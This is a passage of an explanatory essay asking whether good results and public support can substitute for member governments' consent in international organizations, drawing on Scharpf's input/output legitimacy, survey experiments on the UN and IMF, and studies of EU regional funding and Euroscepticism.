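# Can results and public support replace member states' consent in an international organization?

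## What are input legitimacy, output legitimacy and member-state consent?

International organizations are bodies that governments set up, usually by treaty, to do jobs that no country can do well alone. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the response to epidemics. The European Union (EU), which has 27 member states, makes binding law on trade, competition and much else. Member-state consent is governments' agreement to found such an organization, pay for it, carry out its decisions and stay in it. Political scientists have long asked whether an organization could rely on something else instead, such as the good it does or the support of ordinary people.

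Suppose an international health agency runs clinics in thirty countries and offers a treatment that nobody else can supply. In one of those countries, surveys show that people trust the agency more than their own government. That government now wants the clinics shut, perhaps because of the cost or the agency's rules on patient data. The agency's director refuses and expects the government to back down, because the clinics are popular and an election is due next year. An AI body, meaning a hypothetical international organization that develops or controls the most advanced artificial intelligence on behalf of member states, could face the same standoff if its systems produced new medicines and one member turned against it.

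Whether the director is right depends on what the government can take away, and on what sort of support the surveys have picked up.

### What governments supply

An international organization starts with a legal mandate. Fritz Scharpf, who introduced much of the vocabulary in this field, describes how this works in the European case in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003). Before a power moves to the European level, all member governments must agree to the move in treaties that every national parliament ratifies. The same treaties settle who will exercise the power. Even the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates without instructions from any government, received its task of keeping prices stable in this way. One government cannot cancel such a mandate alone, because changing the treaty requires every member's agreement.

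Money is easier for member states to withhold, because most international organizations depend on their members' contributions and a finance ministry can refuse to pay. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, in 2011 after the other members had admitted Palestine, and UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its regular budget. The EU has more powers than other international organizations, but Scharpf reports the political scientist Giandomenico Majone's view that it is mainly a regulator, without significant powers to tax and spend.

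International organizations also depend on states for access to territory. Their clinics, laboratories and data centres have to be in some country, and their foreign staff need visas. North Korea expelled International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009, and they had no way to stay.

Enforcement is the member-state contribution that outsiders most easily overlook. The EU has "no army, no police force, no jails", as Scharpf (2007) puts it in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*, and could not collect even its own court's fines from a member government determined not to pay. National officials and courts carry out practically all EU law. The main exception is competition policy, where the European Commission, the EU's executive, can proceed against companies directly. A government can withdraw enforcement without announcing it, because its inspectors can work slowly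 and its prosecutors can pursue other cases.

Finally, a government can leave the organization. The United Kingdom voted to leave the EU in 2016 and left in 2020. Withdrawal usually involves a notice period and paying some outstanding bills, but it ends the duty to make further contributions.

A government may also have a sound reason to object to an organization that does a great deal of good overall. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) illustrates this with a model in which three countries share a problem that none can solve alone. The possible policies lie on a line, with no agreement at 0, and voters in countries A, B and C prefer policies at 1, 3 and 5 respectively. Each country's loss is the distance between the policy and its preferred point. With no agreement, the losses are 1, 3 and 5, for a total of 9. A policy at 3 cuts the total to 4, the lowest possible,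 but it raises A's loss from 1 to 2, so A vetoes it. B and C can resolve this by paying A one unit each. A's loss is then 0, B's is 1 and C's is 3, so all three are better off than with no agreement.

B and C have to compensate A because A can veto the policy. If an organization could impose the policy at 3 on the grounds that it was popular in B and C, it would not need to compensate A, and it could still report a large total gain.

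### Government by the people and government for the people

Public support is most likely to be able to replace governments in enforcement. If people follow an organization's rules willingly, it matters less that the organization has no police. In *Legitimacy intermediation in the multilevel European polity and its collapse*, Scharpf (2013) argues that legitimacy has this effect because it leads people to accept rules and decisions they dislike, even when they could evade them at little risk. People don't need to be persuaded that a policy is legitimate if it already suits them, but the more they have to sacrifice, the stronger the argument for its legitimacy must be.

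The clinics' popularity is therefore weaker evidence of legitimacy than the director thinks, because patients would come for the treatment whatever they thought of the agency's right to exist. The agency will find out how much legitimacy it has when it first asks for something unwelcome, such as a quarantine, a levy or a rule that some patients must let others go first.

Scharpf distinguishes two kinds of argument that can justify unwelcome demands. In *Die Euro-Rettung als Demokratieproblem* ("The euro rescue as a problem of democracy", 2013), he writes that the idea came to him while he was preparing his first course on democratic theory at the University of Konstanz. The classic authors seemed to use two separate standards, which he labelled with then-fashionable terms from the American political scientist David Easton. The distinction first appeared in print in Scharpf's *Demokratietheorie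 zwischen Utopie und Anpassung* (1970), a book that grew out of an inaugural lecture.

Input legitimacy is a claim to rule based on people's say in decisions. It corresponds to "government by the people" in Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. In the 1998 paper, Scharpf argues that people owe obedience to laws that express their own preferences because they have imposed those laws on themselves. For example, if a village sets its taxes at an open meeting, a villager who voted against a tax must still pay it because they had the same chance as everyone else to stop it.

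Output legitimacy is a claim to rule based on solving people's problems well, as in Lincoln's phrase "government for the people". On this view, people owe obedience because government can deal with problems that they cannot solve individually, through markets or by voluntary cooperation. The European Central Bank is the standard example. Its governors are not elected, and no single government can reverse its interest-rate decisions. Scharpf argues that the bank's authority can rest only on the belief that officials shielded from elections will serve the common good better than politicians would.

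Output legitimacy in Scharpf's sense requires both good results and limits on what rulers may do. Those limits include the courts, individual rights and checks on power that stop officials from serving themselves or mistreating a minority. An agency that cures people but answers to no court therefore meets only the easier part of the standard.

Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) applied the concepts of input and output legitimacy to the EU, and most later writers start from that book. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni report in *On Democracy and "Public Interest" in the EU* that it concludes the EU's democratic legitimacy rests more on policy outputs than on proper procedure. They warn that people often state this with "deceptive simplicity". The warning is fair, because a quick reading suggests that enough output can make up for missing input.

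Scharpf has returned to this question several times with shifting emphasis, but none of the three works discussed here treats output legitimacy as a complete replacement for input legitimacy. In the 2003 paper, Scharpf held that democracies do trade the two off, but that strength in one cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. A national central bank, for example, is independent, but a parliament wrote its instructions and could end its independence by ordinary law. Ten years later, in the essay on the euro rescue, Scharpf leaned toward putting output first, reasoning that nobody can defend coercive power unless it serves the people under it, whereas self-government is a later and more demanding addition. Critics had already complained that ranking output even equal to input falsified the democratic principle. In *De-Constitutionalization and Majority Rule*, Scharpf (2016) then tied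 the two together, arguing that political participation loses its point when the government cannot solve anything, and that a lack of input legitimacy may eventually destroy the effectiveness of an authority that answers to nobody.

Both kinds of argument also depend on who "the people" are. They assume a group whose members accept that they belong together, since otherwise nobody can say whose preferences should count or whose common interest the rulers should serve. Scharpf borrows an example from the lawyer Joseph Weiler, in which Germany absorbs Denmark and promises the Danes full representation in the German parliament. The Danes would not feel that they still governed themselves. A health agency with 75 percent support across thirty countries has the same problem if most people in the thirty-first do not regard the other thirty as entitled to decide for them.

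Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) added a third category, throughput legitimacy, to Scharpf's two. It is a claim to rule based on making decisions openly, accountably and competently in the stage between input and output. Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, complained that scholars had studied what citizens asked for and what policies achieved but had no general theory of what happened in between. Her tests are whether officials work efficiently, whether someone can hold them responsible, whether citizens can get the information, and whether organized groups can take part. The health agency would pass some of these tests by publishing its trial data and consulting patients' associations before it changed its rules.

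Schmidt admits that the line between input and throughput is blurred. A patients' association may count as input when it lobbies the agency, but it counts as throughput when it sits on the agency's drafting committee. Throughput still matters to an organization in conflict with a member government, because the organization's own staff can supply good procedure but cannot hold a national election. Schmidt sees this division in the EU, where output and throughput come mainly from the European level and input comes largely from the national level.

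### Popularity and the right to rule

The director's surveys measure perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that an institution uses its authority appropriately. Researchers usually measure it by asking about confidence or trust. Normative legitimacy is an institution's right to rule by moral standards, whatever people believe. A dictator may win public confidence through propaganda without having any right to rule, and people in a frightened town may distrust a fair court. Deciding whether public support could ever entitle an organization to override a government therefore requires moral arguments, which polls cannot provide.

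Trust surveys are a limited guide even to behaviour. Scharpf hesitates to put much weight on Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, because what people say is only loosely connected to what they do. Conduct seems a better sign, and Scharpf suggests looking at falling turnout, violent protest or tax evasion. But conduct is also ambiguous, since people who pay their taxes may believe in the state or may fear punishment. It is even harder to use for an international organization, because citizens so rarely deal with one directly that there is hardly any conduct to observe.

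Easton distinguished specific support, which is approval that depends on what an institution has recently delivered, from diffuse support, which is lasting goodwill that survives decisions people dislike. He compared diffuse support to a reservoir. An American who is furious about a Supreme Court ruling but would still oppose any attempt to weaken the court shows diffuse support. A patient who praises the agency this year but wouldn't mind if it disappeared once a rival sold the same drug shows specific support. Surveys tend to hide this difference because both people would give the same answer to a question about trust.

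Output legitimacy and specific support are easy to confuse because both concern results. Output legitimacy is a justification for holding power, whereas specific support is public opinion, which can turn against an institution that still performs well. Sustained good results might also build diffuse support, but that is a claim about how people react, and it could be false.

Easton also distinguished support for the current office-holders from support for the system of rules that puts them in office and support for the political community as a whole. Scharpf uses this distinction to explain why national governments survive bad decisions. A citizen who hates a new tax can still think that parliament had the right to pass it, and one who despises parliament may still feel loyal to the country. The EU has much less support of these broader kinds. Scharpf judges that it has a very weak claim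 on people's loyalty as a community and that, as a system of rule, it lacks ordinary democratic politics, with no Europe-wide parties or media and no European government that voters could remove. A younger and narrower agency would presumably have even less of this support, so each of its decisions would have to be acceptable on its own merits.

### Legitimacy that reaches citizens through their own governments

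The EU had been reshaping national economies for decades before the euro crisis, yet it surprisingly met little open resistance, and people rarely protested against it in the streets. Scharpf's explanation is that citizens were accepting their own governments and were not really being asked to accept the EU.

On this argument, citizens obey national tax offices, agencies and courts, usually without knowing whether a rule began in Brussels or at home. If they dislike a rule, the only politicians they know they can remove are the national ones. The national government in turn obeys the EU because it agreed to the treaties, takes part in making most of the laws and wants the benefits of membership. The EU is in this sense a "government of governments". It needs ministers, judges and civil servants to see it as legitimate, and whatever legitimacy it has with everybody else comes from them.

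The outbreak of BSE, or mad cow disease, shows how the EU borrows legitimacy from its member states. Scharpf recounts that after EU institutions handled the scare badly, national governments had to slaughter healthy cattle, and national police had to deal with protesters who tried to stop them. Germany had committed itself to destroying 400,000 cows, but the number fell to 80,000 after violent protests and some recovery in the beef market. Two national ministers resigned, but nobody in Brussels had to face the voters. Scharpf concludes that, as far as private citizens are concerned, the EU's authority depends entirely on the legitimacy of its member states.

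Scharpf's later work qualifies the word "entirely." Governments take no part in the decisions of the ECB and the EU's Court of Justice, so they cannot lend those decisions legitimacy. The justification has to come from output alone, and it weakens when the output disappoints, as it did in the euro crisis. Scharpf also concedes that much of what the EU does cannot be credibly traced back through a government and a parliament to anybody's vote. The account holds best for laws that ministers have negotiated and must then defend at home. It also assumes that the member states are democracies. A government that nobody can vote out has little input legitimacy to lend, and in a dispute with an organization it may have a weaker claim to speak for its people than a freely elected government would.

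Still, the implications are mostly unwelcome for an organization that hopes to bypass a government. It would lose the legitimacy it borrows from that government just when it needed it, and it would no longer have a national minister to take the blame for an unpopular rule. An elected government could also point out that voters can dismiss it but not the agency's director. And if people do not know which of their burdens come from an international organization, they may not know which of their benefits do either.

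### Four steps from a benefit to political pressure

Public support can replace member-state consent only if a benefit turns into pressure on the government that objects, which takes four steps.

1. People notice a benefit. A cured patient does. The epidemic that never arrived and the price that did not rise are much harder to see, and preventing such things is a large part of what international organizations do.

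2. They credit the organization for it. The doctor in the clinic may be on the national payroll and the sign over the door may carry the health ministry's name. A government that wants the credit is well placed to take it, because it usually runs the last stage of delivery.

3. They give the organization lasting support. Gratitude for a treatment is specific support. To be of use in a conflict it has to last through a bad year, a scandal or an unwelcome rule, and through a campaign by a government telling people that the agency is foreign, wasteful or dangerous.

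4. Their support makes it costly for the government to defy the organization. People may wish the clinics to stay open and still vote on taxes or immigration. For a government to feel the cost, enough of them must care enough to change their vote, go on strike or march, or else an opposition party must see an opening and promise to reverse the decision.

All four have to happen in the country whose government objects. Public support in the other twenty-nine countries does not threaten that government's ministers. It may encourage the other governments to apply pressure, but that would again rely on member states' consent. A government can stop a payment or cancel visas within weeks, while voters may have to wait years for their next chance to punish it. By then the staff have left, and the patients have found other care or gone without. The director in the example has an election next year,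 which is sooner than most directors could hope for. The government has to believe before the clinics close that it could lose votes, and it may conclude from the same surveys that people like the agency but will not vote on the issue.

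## Do people judge international organizations by results or by procedures?

Scharpf's distinction between giving people a say and producing good results began as an argument about when rulers deserve obedience. Other political scientists applied it to public opinion, asking whether people have more confidence in an international organization after learning that it works well or after learning that it decides things openly and fairly. The answer matters to the health agency from the earlier example because the agency can improve its results largely by its own efforts, whereas giving citizens or poorer countries a bigger say would usually require the member governments to change its rules.

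Ordinary polls are a poor way to find out whether people judge international organizations by results or by procedures. People who like the United Nations (UN) may believe it is effective because they like it, so a link between the two opinions does not show which came first. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to groups, giving each group different information, and asking everyone the same question. A clear difference between the groups' answers must then come from the information.

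### Six sentences about an organization

In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) report such an experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. The polling company YouGov surveyed them online between September and November 2016. Most respondents read a one-sentence description of an organization and then rated their confidence in it from 0 (none at all) to 10 (complete). A control group gave a rating without reading a description.

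Each person went through three rounds of this, in random order. One was about the UN's work on military conflicts, one about its work on climate change, and one about the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble.

Earlier scholars tended to treat democracy as a matter of procedure and effectiveness as a matter of performance. Dellmuth and colleagues dropped these pairings, because an organization can also have efficient procedures or make the countries it works in more democratic. They wrote one sentence about procedure and one about performance for each of three qualities: democratic, technocratic (competent and expert) and fair.

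| What the sentence said | How the researchers classified it | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its actions strengthen democracy in affected countries | Democratic performance | 0.528 |
| It responds on time | Technocratic procedure (efficient decision-making) | 0.460 |
| It holds its meetings in public | Democratic procedure | 0.425 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | Fair performance | 0.383 |
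| Its actions are effective | Technocratic performance (effective problem-solving) | 0.368 |
| All countries have an equal say in its decisions | Fair procedure | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. The three performance sentences raised confidence by an average of 0.43 points and the three procedure sentences by 0.38. Dellmuth and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to trace legitimacy to performance or procedure alone, and these results support that conclusion. The ranking of the effects is less certain because the researchers compared each group only with the control group, not with one another.

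The classification is also debatable. Someone living through a financial crisis would probably call a prompt response a result, and the sentence about strengthening democracy appeals to people's wish to have a say. If those two sentences swapped categories, both averages would be 0.40. Schmidt's difficulty in defining the limits of throughput recurs here, because people outside universities have no reason to sort an organization's virtues into these categories.

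The plainest statement of output legitimacy, that the organization's actions are effective, had the fifth-largest effect of the six. That effect was real but modest. Dellmuth and colleagues point out that even the largest effect, 0.528, was only about as big as the control group's average difference in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF. Differences between countries were much larger. *Communication about Procedure and Performance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg 2023), a later analysis of the same survey, reports average confidence of 6.2 in the Philippines, 4.8 in South Africa, 3.9 in Germany and 3.6 in the United States among people who had read no sentence. Learning that an organization is effective raised confidence by about a seventh of the gap between the American and Filipino averages.

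An equal say may have had a weak effect because the IMF weights its members' votes largely by their economic size, so respondents who knew this had reason to disbelieve the sentence. An equal say can also attract some voters in powerful countries and put off others. Brutger's *At What Cost?*, an experiment with Americans, found that liberals dislike US dominance of international organizations because it makes the organizations seem less fair. The results also broadly supported the paper's theory that conservatives respond better to hearing about American influence.

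### Why the effects differed between organizations

The results are less uniform when the three rounds are analyzed separately. Five of the six sentences, all except the equal-say sentence, significantly raised confidence in the IMF. For the UN's security work, only the two sentences about democracy had a significant effect, and for its climate work, none did. Each of these comparisons uses fewer answers than the combined analysis, so a small effect could easily have gone undetected.

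Dellmuth and colleagues offer several explanations. People may demand more of an organization that has power over them, and the IMF's loan conditions can reach deep into a country's budget, while the UN climate convention can compel governments to do very little. People may also care less about how the UN fights climate change because the goal seems so worthwhile in itself. Finally, critics have long attacked economic organizations on many grounds, including secrecy, unfairness and failure, which may have taught the public to judge them by more standards.

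Familiarity could matter too, because a new fact should change an opinion less when the opinion is already well formed. More people know the UN than the IMF, and the climate talks had recently been in the news because governments had signed the Paris Agreement less than a year before the survey. Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because it does not account for why sentences about democracy changed opinions of the UN's security role while sentences about effectiveness did not. The three cases differ in power, purpose and fame, and the experiment cannot separate these influences.

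The later analysis added a regional organization for each country: the EU in Germany, the African Union in South Africa, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in the Philippines and the North American Free Trade Agreement in the United States. None of the six sentences significantly changed confidence in any of these organizations. Including them reduced the overall effects to between 0.241 and 0.419. The evidence is limited because respondents in only one country rated each regional organization, but it fits the idea that people's views of organizations they know are harder to change.

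Dellmuth and Tallberg also found weak and uneven effects within individual countries. Americans responded to the sentences about timeliness and equal benefits, while no sentence had a significant effect in Germany or South Africa. In the Philippines, telling people that an organization was effective lowered their confidence in it. Dellmuth and Tallberg suggest that Filipinos already expected so much that mild praise disappointed them. The result may also be due to chance, because testing six sentences in four countries gives 24 chances for an odd result. If their explanation is right, an agency that is already very popular has little to gain from further proof that it works.

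### Power and purpose alongside results

Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, studied how people weigh an organization's powers, aims, procedures and results together. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people compare invented options whose features vary at random. In May 2019, 2,044 Germans and 2,048 Americans each saw four pairs of fictional organizations, chose one from each pair and rated their confidence in both from 1 to 9.

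| Change in the description | Effect in the US | Effect in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| From limited to extensive power over member countries | −0.221 | −0.182 |
| From only powerful countries having a say to citizens having a say | +0.554 | +0.634 |
| From confidential to public decision-making | about +0.457 | about +0.457 |
| From benefiting some countries more to benefiting all equally | +0.316 | +0.374 |
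| From solving few important problems to solving most of them | +0.293 | +0.393 |

In this comparison, people judged international organizations more by their procedures than by their results. In the United States, giving citizens a say mattered nearly twice as much as solving most problems, and in Germany about 1.6 times as much. The size of the difference depends partly on the starting points, because people especially dislike an organization in which only powerful countries have a say.

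In both Germany and the United States, people had less confidence in an organization with extensive power over member countries than in one with limited power, while "some" power made no difference. If an organization needed extensive power to go from solving few problems to solving most of them, and the effects simply add up, its net gain in confidence would be 0.21 points in Germany and only 0.07 in the United States. Among Americans, the added power would cancel about three-quarters of the gain from better results.

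Other studies of authority have had different results. Dellmuth and Tallberg cite an earlier experiment on environmental decisions by Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi, in which majority voting between countries and automatic enforcement at home did not significantly affect perceived legitimacy. They also cite Schlipphak and colleagues, who found that authority raises legitimacy among people with an international outlook and lowers it among nationalists.

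Oddly, Americans in the conjoint experiment who thought international cooperation was a bad thing did not react to extensive power, while those who were neutral or favourable towards cooperation did. Dellmuth and Tallberg suspect that the hostile group had already made up its mind. Extensive power probably reduces public confidence in an organization somewhat, but how much depends on the audience and the wording. None of these descriptions mentioned an organization using its power against a member government that had refused consent, which might provoke a stronger reaction.

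The organization's purpose also mattered when everything else was equal. Compared with a body that works for peace and security, Germans had 0.401 points less confidence in one that promotes free trade and 0.267 less in one that promotes public health. Americans had 0.309 points less confidence in one that works on climate and 0.177 less in one that promotes free trade. The American result on climate is hard to reconcile with the idea that the UN's climate role wins people over by its purpose alone. The negative reaction to climate work came from Republicans. They also had less confidence in organizations that fight poverty, while Democrats preferred those organizations.

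The German result on health suggests that curing people would not protect the agency with the clinics from criticism. However, the survey took place before the COVID-19 pandemic, and attitudes to international health work may have changed since.

These figures come only from respondents who passed an attention check, which told them to tick both red and green when asked for their favourite colour. About 66 percent of the Americans and 54 percent of the Germans passed. The main estimates therefore leave out inattentive voters, who are part of any real electorate. Including the respondents who failed changed most results little, although the American penalty for free trade disappeared.

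Dellmuth and Tallberg then used the results to predict confidence in the least and most attractive organizations they could construct. The predicted scores ranged from 4.2 to 5.9 in Germany and from about 4.3 to about 6 in the United States. Even the most attractive organization would thus score only about one point above the middle of the scale.

### Can good results excuse poor procedures?

Comparing the size of separate effects does not show whether people will accept less of one thing in return for more of another. *Public opinion and international organizations*, a research overview by Dellmuth and Tallberg (2025), mentions a relevant study by Bernauer, Mohrenberg and Koubi (2020). The study consisted of three experiments on agreements to reduce air pollution that drifts across European borders, with about 3,000 people in each of Germany and the United Kingdom. The researchers varied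 how countries reached and carried out an agreement, as well as how much pollution it would cut, what it would cost and how the benefits compared between countries.

Information about outcomes and information about procedures both affected support. The prospect of good or bad outcomes hardly changed how people judged the process, so a promising agreement did not make them less demanding about how governments had reached it. But a bad process made people less tolerant of bad outcomes.

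These experiments partly support Scharpf's doubts about trading input against output. Good procedure offered some protection when results disappointed, but good results did little to make up for poor procedure. An organization that relies on its results would need the opposite. It would also be most vulnerable in a bad year, when it had neither good results nor a process that people respected.

### Approving of a policy and trusting the institution

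Confidence, trust and support for a policy can change independently. Allen and Sahasrabuddhe (2025) measured two of these in a pair of survey experiments on the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, whose decisions affect credit far beyond the United States. They gave people information about the bank's global role, some of it about procedures and some about performance. According to Dellmuth and Tallberg, information about performance raised support for the bank's policies but did not affect trust in the bank, while information about procedures affected trust but not support.

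Support for a policy resembles Easton's specific support, and trust in the institution is closer to diffuse support, although trust measured on one afternoon may not last. If the same pattern holds for international organizations, successful clinics would make people want the clinics to stay open but would not make them much more attached to the agency. Results would then build diffuse support only if people also came to value how the agency works, for example because it publishes its failures or treats patients from every region alike.

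This seems to conflict with the 2019 experiment, in which a sentence about effectiveness did raise confidence. The different questions may explain this. Dellmuth and colleagues chose "confidence" because they regard it as a general faith in an institution that goes beyond satisfaction with its latest decisions. But respondents who have just read that the IMF is effective, and are asked only about confidence, may use that answer to say that the IMF sounds effective. If so, some of the 0.368 rise in confidence was specific support. Asking about policies and trust separately lets people approve of an organization's policies without saying they trust it.

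Another possibility is that Americans' trust in the Federal Reserve depends more on politics than on performance. *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve* (Binder, Couture and Smit, 2025) found that in every year from 2001 to 2023, trust was highest among members of the president's party. The pattern changed in 2025, when Republicans still trusted the bank less than Democrats did even though a Republican had become president. Partisanship could explain why news of good performance left trust unchanged, but it explains less well why information about procedures still had an effect.

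The Federal Reserve is a national institution, and two experiments in one country cannot settle how people will treat a foreign one. The experiments still give reason to doubt that approval of results turns into loyalty by itself. People also learn about results by living with them, which field studies of real benefits test more directly than a questionnaire can.

### From a survey answer to taking sides

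The sentences in the 2019 experiment were short, positive and hypothetical, and nobody contradicted them. Dellmuth and colleagues argue that this probably makes their estimates too low, because real organizations can show their qualities repeatedly and because people generally react more strongly to bad news than to good. The argument about repetition is reasonable for an organization that gets steady, friendly coverage. But in a dispute, people's stronger reaction to bad news would help the government attacking the agency, and the effect would also depend on who delivered the message.

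The researchers also asked for people's ratings right after the sentence and did not check weeks later whether the effect had lasted. Koru and Mutz, whose work Dellmuth and Tallberg summarize, interviewed the same Americans in five waves and found that they held fairly stable views of international organizations and rarely distinguished one from another. This stability suggests that the small rises in these experiments either fade or seldom occur outside them. If people barely tell international organizations apart, one agency's good results may do little to improve their opinion of that agency in particular.

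Respondents give up nothing by rating an organization more highly, whereas opposing their own government may take time, money or a vote. In another study covered by the same overview, Chang and colleagues ran experiments involving more than 22 million Facebook users in five countries. They found that appeals to an organization's legitimacy had little effect on people's willingness to donate, even though giving money is far easier than voting against a party one otherwise supports.

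DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025) come closer to testing whether people will side with an institution against a government. In a survey experiment in the United States, they found that support for the central bank's independence rose when people learned that the president would gain influence if the bank became less independent. People's views of an independent body therefore depend partly on who would take over its powers, and asking only about confidence in that body does not measure this.

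Patients who distrust their health minister may therefore defend the health agency's clinics more firmly than one would expect from their ratings of the agency, while those who trust the minister may accept a takeover even if they rate the agency highly. The American respondents were choosing between two institutions of their own country, whereas the patients would be choosing between their elected government and an organization based abroad. They would have to weigh the treatment against their country's right to decide.

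## Do visible benefits win lasting support for the institution that provides them?

Before surveys tested the idea, David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist in Britain, set out the hope that useful services would win people over to international institutions. He published *A Working Peace System* in 1943, while other reformers were drafting constitutions for a post-war world federation. Mitrany expected governments to reject any such constitution because it would ask them to give up sovereignty openly. He proposed a separate international agency for each job, such as railways, shipping, aviation or disease control, with only the powers that job required. One of his models was the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency that built dams and sold electricity across seven states without any change to the US constitution. He expected people who relied on such services to gradually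 look beyond their own government for what they needed, and national loyalty to weaken without anyone attacking it.

Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, developed a more hard-headed version of the idea in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, the six-country body that later grew into the EU. Haas defined political integration as a process in which political actors in several countries shift their loyalties, expectations and activities to a new centre with authority over the old states. These actors were mainly trade unions, employers' associations, parties and officials, and ordinary voters played little part. A steel producers' association, for example, would find that decisions about its market came from Luxembourg, start lobbying there, and end up wanting the new authority to keep its powers. In the 1960s the French president, Charles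 de Gaulle, held up further transfers of power, and by 1975 Haas was calling theories of regional integration obsolescent.

Mitrany's version of the argument depends on ordinary people noticing who serves them. The Universal Postal Union has helped letters cross borders since 1874, but few people who send a letter abroad have heard of it, let alone feel loyal to it.

### EU regional funds and Euroscepticism

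The EU's Cohesion Policy, which pays for roads, training, business grants and much else in poorer regions, is close to a full-scale trial of Mitrany's idea. It takes about a third of the EU budget, or up to €392 billion for 2021 to 2027. Because the money goes to poor regions, which have other reasons to be discontented, comparing regions that get a lot with regions that get little would be misleading. Economists can instead use a regression discontinuity design, which compares regions just above and just below a funding threshold. Regions whose economic output per head is below 75 percent of the EU average qualify for much larger sums, but a region at 74 percent is otherwise much like one at 76. If opinion of the EU jumps at the threshold, the money is the most likely cause.

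*Eu transfers and euroscepticism* (Borin, Macchi and Mancini, 2018) applied the design to European Social Survey answers. It estimated that, in regions that had received EU transfers for a long time, an extra €1,000 per inhabitant between 2000 and 2014 cut the share of Eurosceptics by about 8 percentage points and support for anti-EU parties by 10. Opposition to trade and immigration hardly changed, so the transfers seem to have changed people's view of the EU rather than their broader outlook.

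The results for voting are similar. Gold and Lehr (2025), in *Paying Off Populism*, found that funding lowered the far-right share in European Parliament elections by about 2.8 points near the threshold, roughly a fifth of what those parties usually won there. The far left's share did not change. They estimate that each extra €100 per inhabitant over a funding period of about seven years lowered the far-right share by 0.6 points.

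Surveys of the same kinds of region found that funding raised the share of people who thought their country benefited from the EU by about 5 points, and lowered the share with a negative view of it by about 5 points, from roughly a quarter. The share with a positive view rose much less. The money apparently made people less hostile without making many of them fond of the EU. Reduced hostility may be enough to keep an anti-EU party out of office, but an organization in conflict with a government needs people who will make an effort to support it.

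Bayerlein and Diermeier (2025), in *Exchanging money for love?*, report no general relationship between this funding and support for the EU. They began by observing that the newer member states became the largest recipients while moving from the strongest support for integration to the strongest opposition. Their result may be compatible with the threshold studies. Gold and Lehr compare regions within the same country at the same election, so their results do not capture a nationwide turn against the EU. A funded region can be less hostile to the EU than its neighbours even as the whole country, which elects the government, grows more hostile.

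### The Welsh border and the Brexit vote

In the 2016 referendum, voters in Wales decided directly whether to leave the EU, which had been sending them money. West Wales and the Valleys had qualified for the highest rate of EU funding since 2000 and received about €2 billion in each seven-year budget period, compared with about €300 million for neighbouring East Wales. Officials had drawn the boundary between the two regions in 1998, and it had no administrative or political meaning apart from EU funding.

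Crescenzi, Di Cataldo and Giua (2020), in *It's not about the money. EU funds, local opportunities, and Euroscepticism*, compared electoral wards on either side of that line. If EU funding increased support for the EU, the remain vote should have been higher on the western side. Their preferred estimates of the difference ranged from 1.3 points lower to 0.4 points higher, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

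The funds did seem to increase support for Remain where unemployment had fallen. Among wards within 10 kilometres of the line, each one-point fall in unemployment between 2001 and 2011 was associated with about 1.8 more points for Remain on the heavily funded side and about 0.5 on the other. Most of these results are significant only at the 10 percent level, and the study cannot show that EU projects created the jobs. In the average ward, unemployment had risen a little over the decade, so many voters had received the funding without seeing the improvement it was supposed to bring. The pattern was stronger in areas with more graduates, perhaps because people there knew more about the EU's projects.

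Circumstances also discouraged gratitude. Cohesion Policy paid for about 30 percent of capital investment in the Welsh economy, yet the campaign barely mentioned it. Leave campaigners talked about what Britain paid in, and Britain was the second-largest net contributor after Germany. A voter in the Valleys could like a new road and still conclude that the EU had built it with British money. Critics can raise the same objection to any organization funded by its members.

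The result in Italy was different. According to Gold and Lehr on VoxEU, a comparison of municipalities near the border between heavily and lightly funded regions found that EU money cut the populist vote by about 10 percent in the 2013 general election. The Welsh result therefore cannot be generalized to Europe as a whole, though Wales remains the case in which people voted on EU membership itself.

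### Who feels the benefit?

People in the same region do not benefit equally. In *A False Promise for the Left Behind*, Lang and Lattmann (2026) matched Eurobarometer surveys from 1990 to 2019 to the 75 percent threshold and split the respondents by occupation.

| Group | Rise in support for the EU, regions nearest the threshold | Rise, regions within 20 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 points | 8 points |
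| Business owners | 22 points | 16 points |
| Managers | 16 points | 14 points |
| Unskilled manufacturing workers | 1 point (not significant) | 7 points (not significant) |
| People outside the labour force | 2 points (not significant) | 3 points (not significant) |

Lang and Lattmann attribute the pattern to how the money is distributed. Firms apply for it, larger firms tend to win it, and managers write the applications and run the projects. A worker hired with the grant may never learn where the wage came from. The statistical evidence is strong for a gap between managers and people outside the labour force, but not for one between managers and unskilled workers. Borin and colleagues, using a different survey, found that the funds raised support about equally in all social groups, including the poorest. The disagreement matters because people at the bottom of the social scale are the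 ones the EU has most trouble winning over.

In July 2025 Lang and Lattmann also ran an experiment with about 2,000 Germans. Some read about the regional funds, looked at a picture of the sign that marks an EU-funded project, and wrote down what they thought. One replied, "Very good, I have my current job because of EU funding!" Another called it all lies. On average the information had no effect, and trust in the EU rose only among managers, people in the top fifth of incomes and people with degrees. Splitting 2,000 people into so many groups makes chance findings more likely, but the researchers had predicted this pattern. Germany also gets little of the money per person, and such a sign might have more effect in Poland or Portugal.

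Personal gain probably isn't the whole explanation. Gold and Lehr found that funding improved people's view of the EU without making them more optimistic about the economy, which is odd if they were responding to their own prospects. LSE's *The effect of EU spending on support for the integration process* (2015) suggests that people can also see a transfer as a sign of solidarity, depending on their identity and how closely they follow politics. Someone who already feels European may see a new bridge as a sign of European solidarity, while a committed nationalist may see it only as useful infrastructure.

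### AIDS drugs and vaccines

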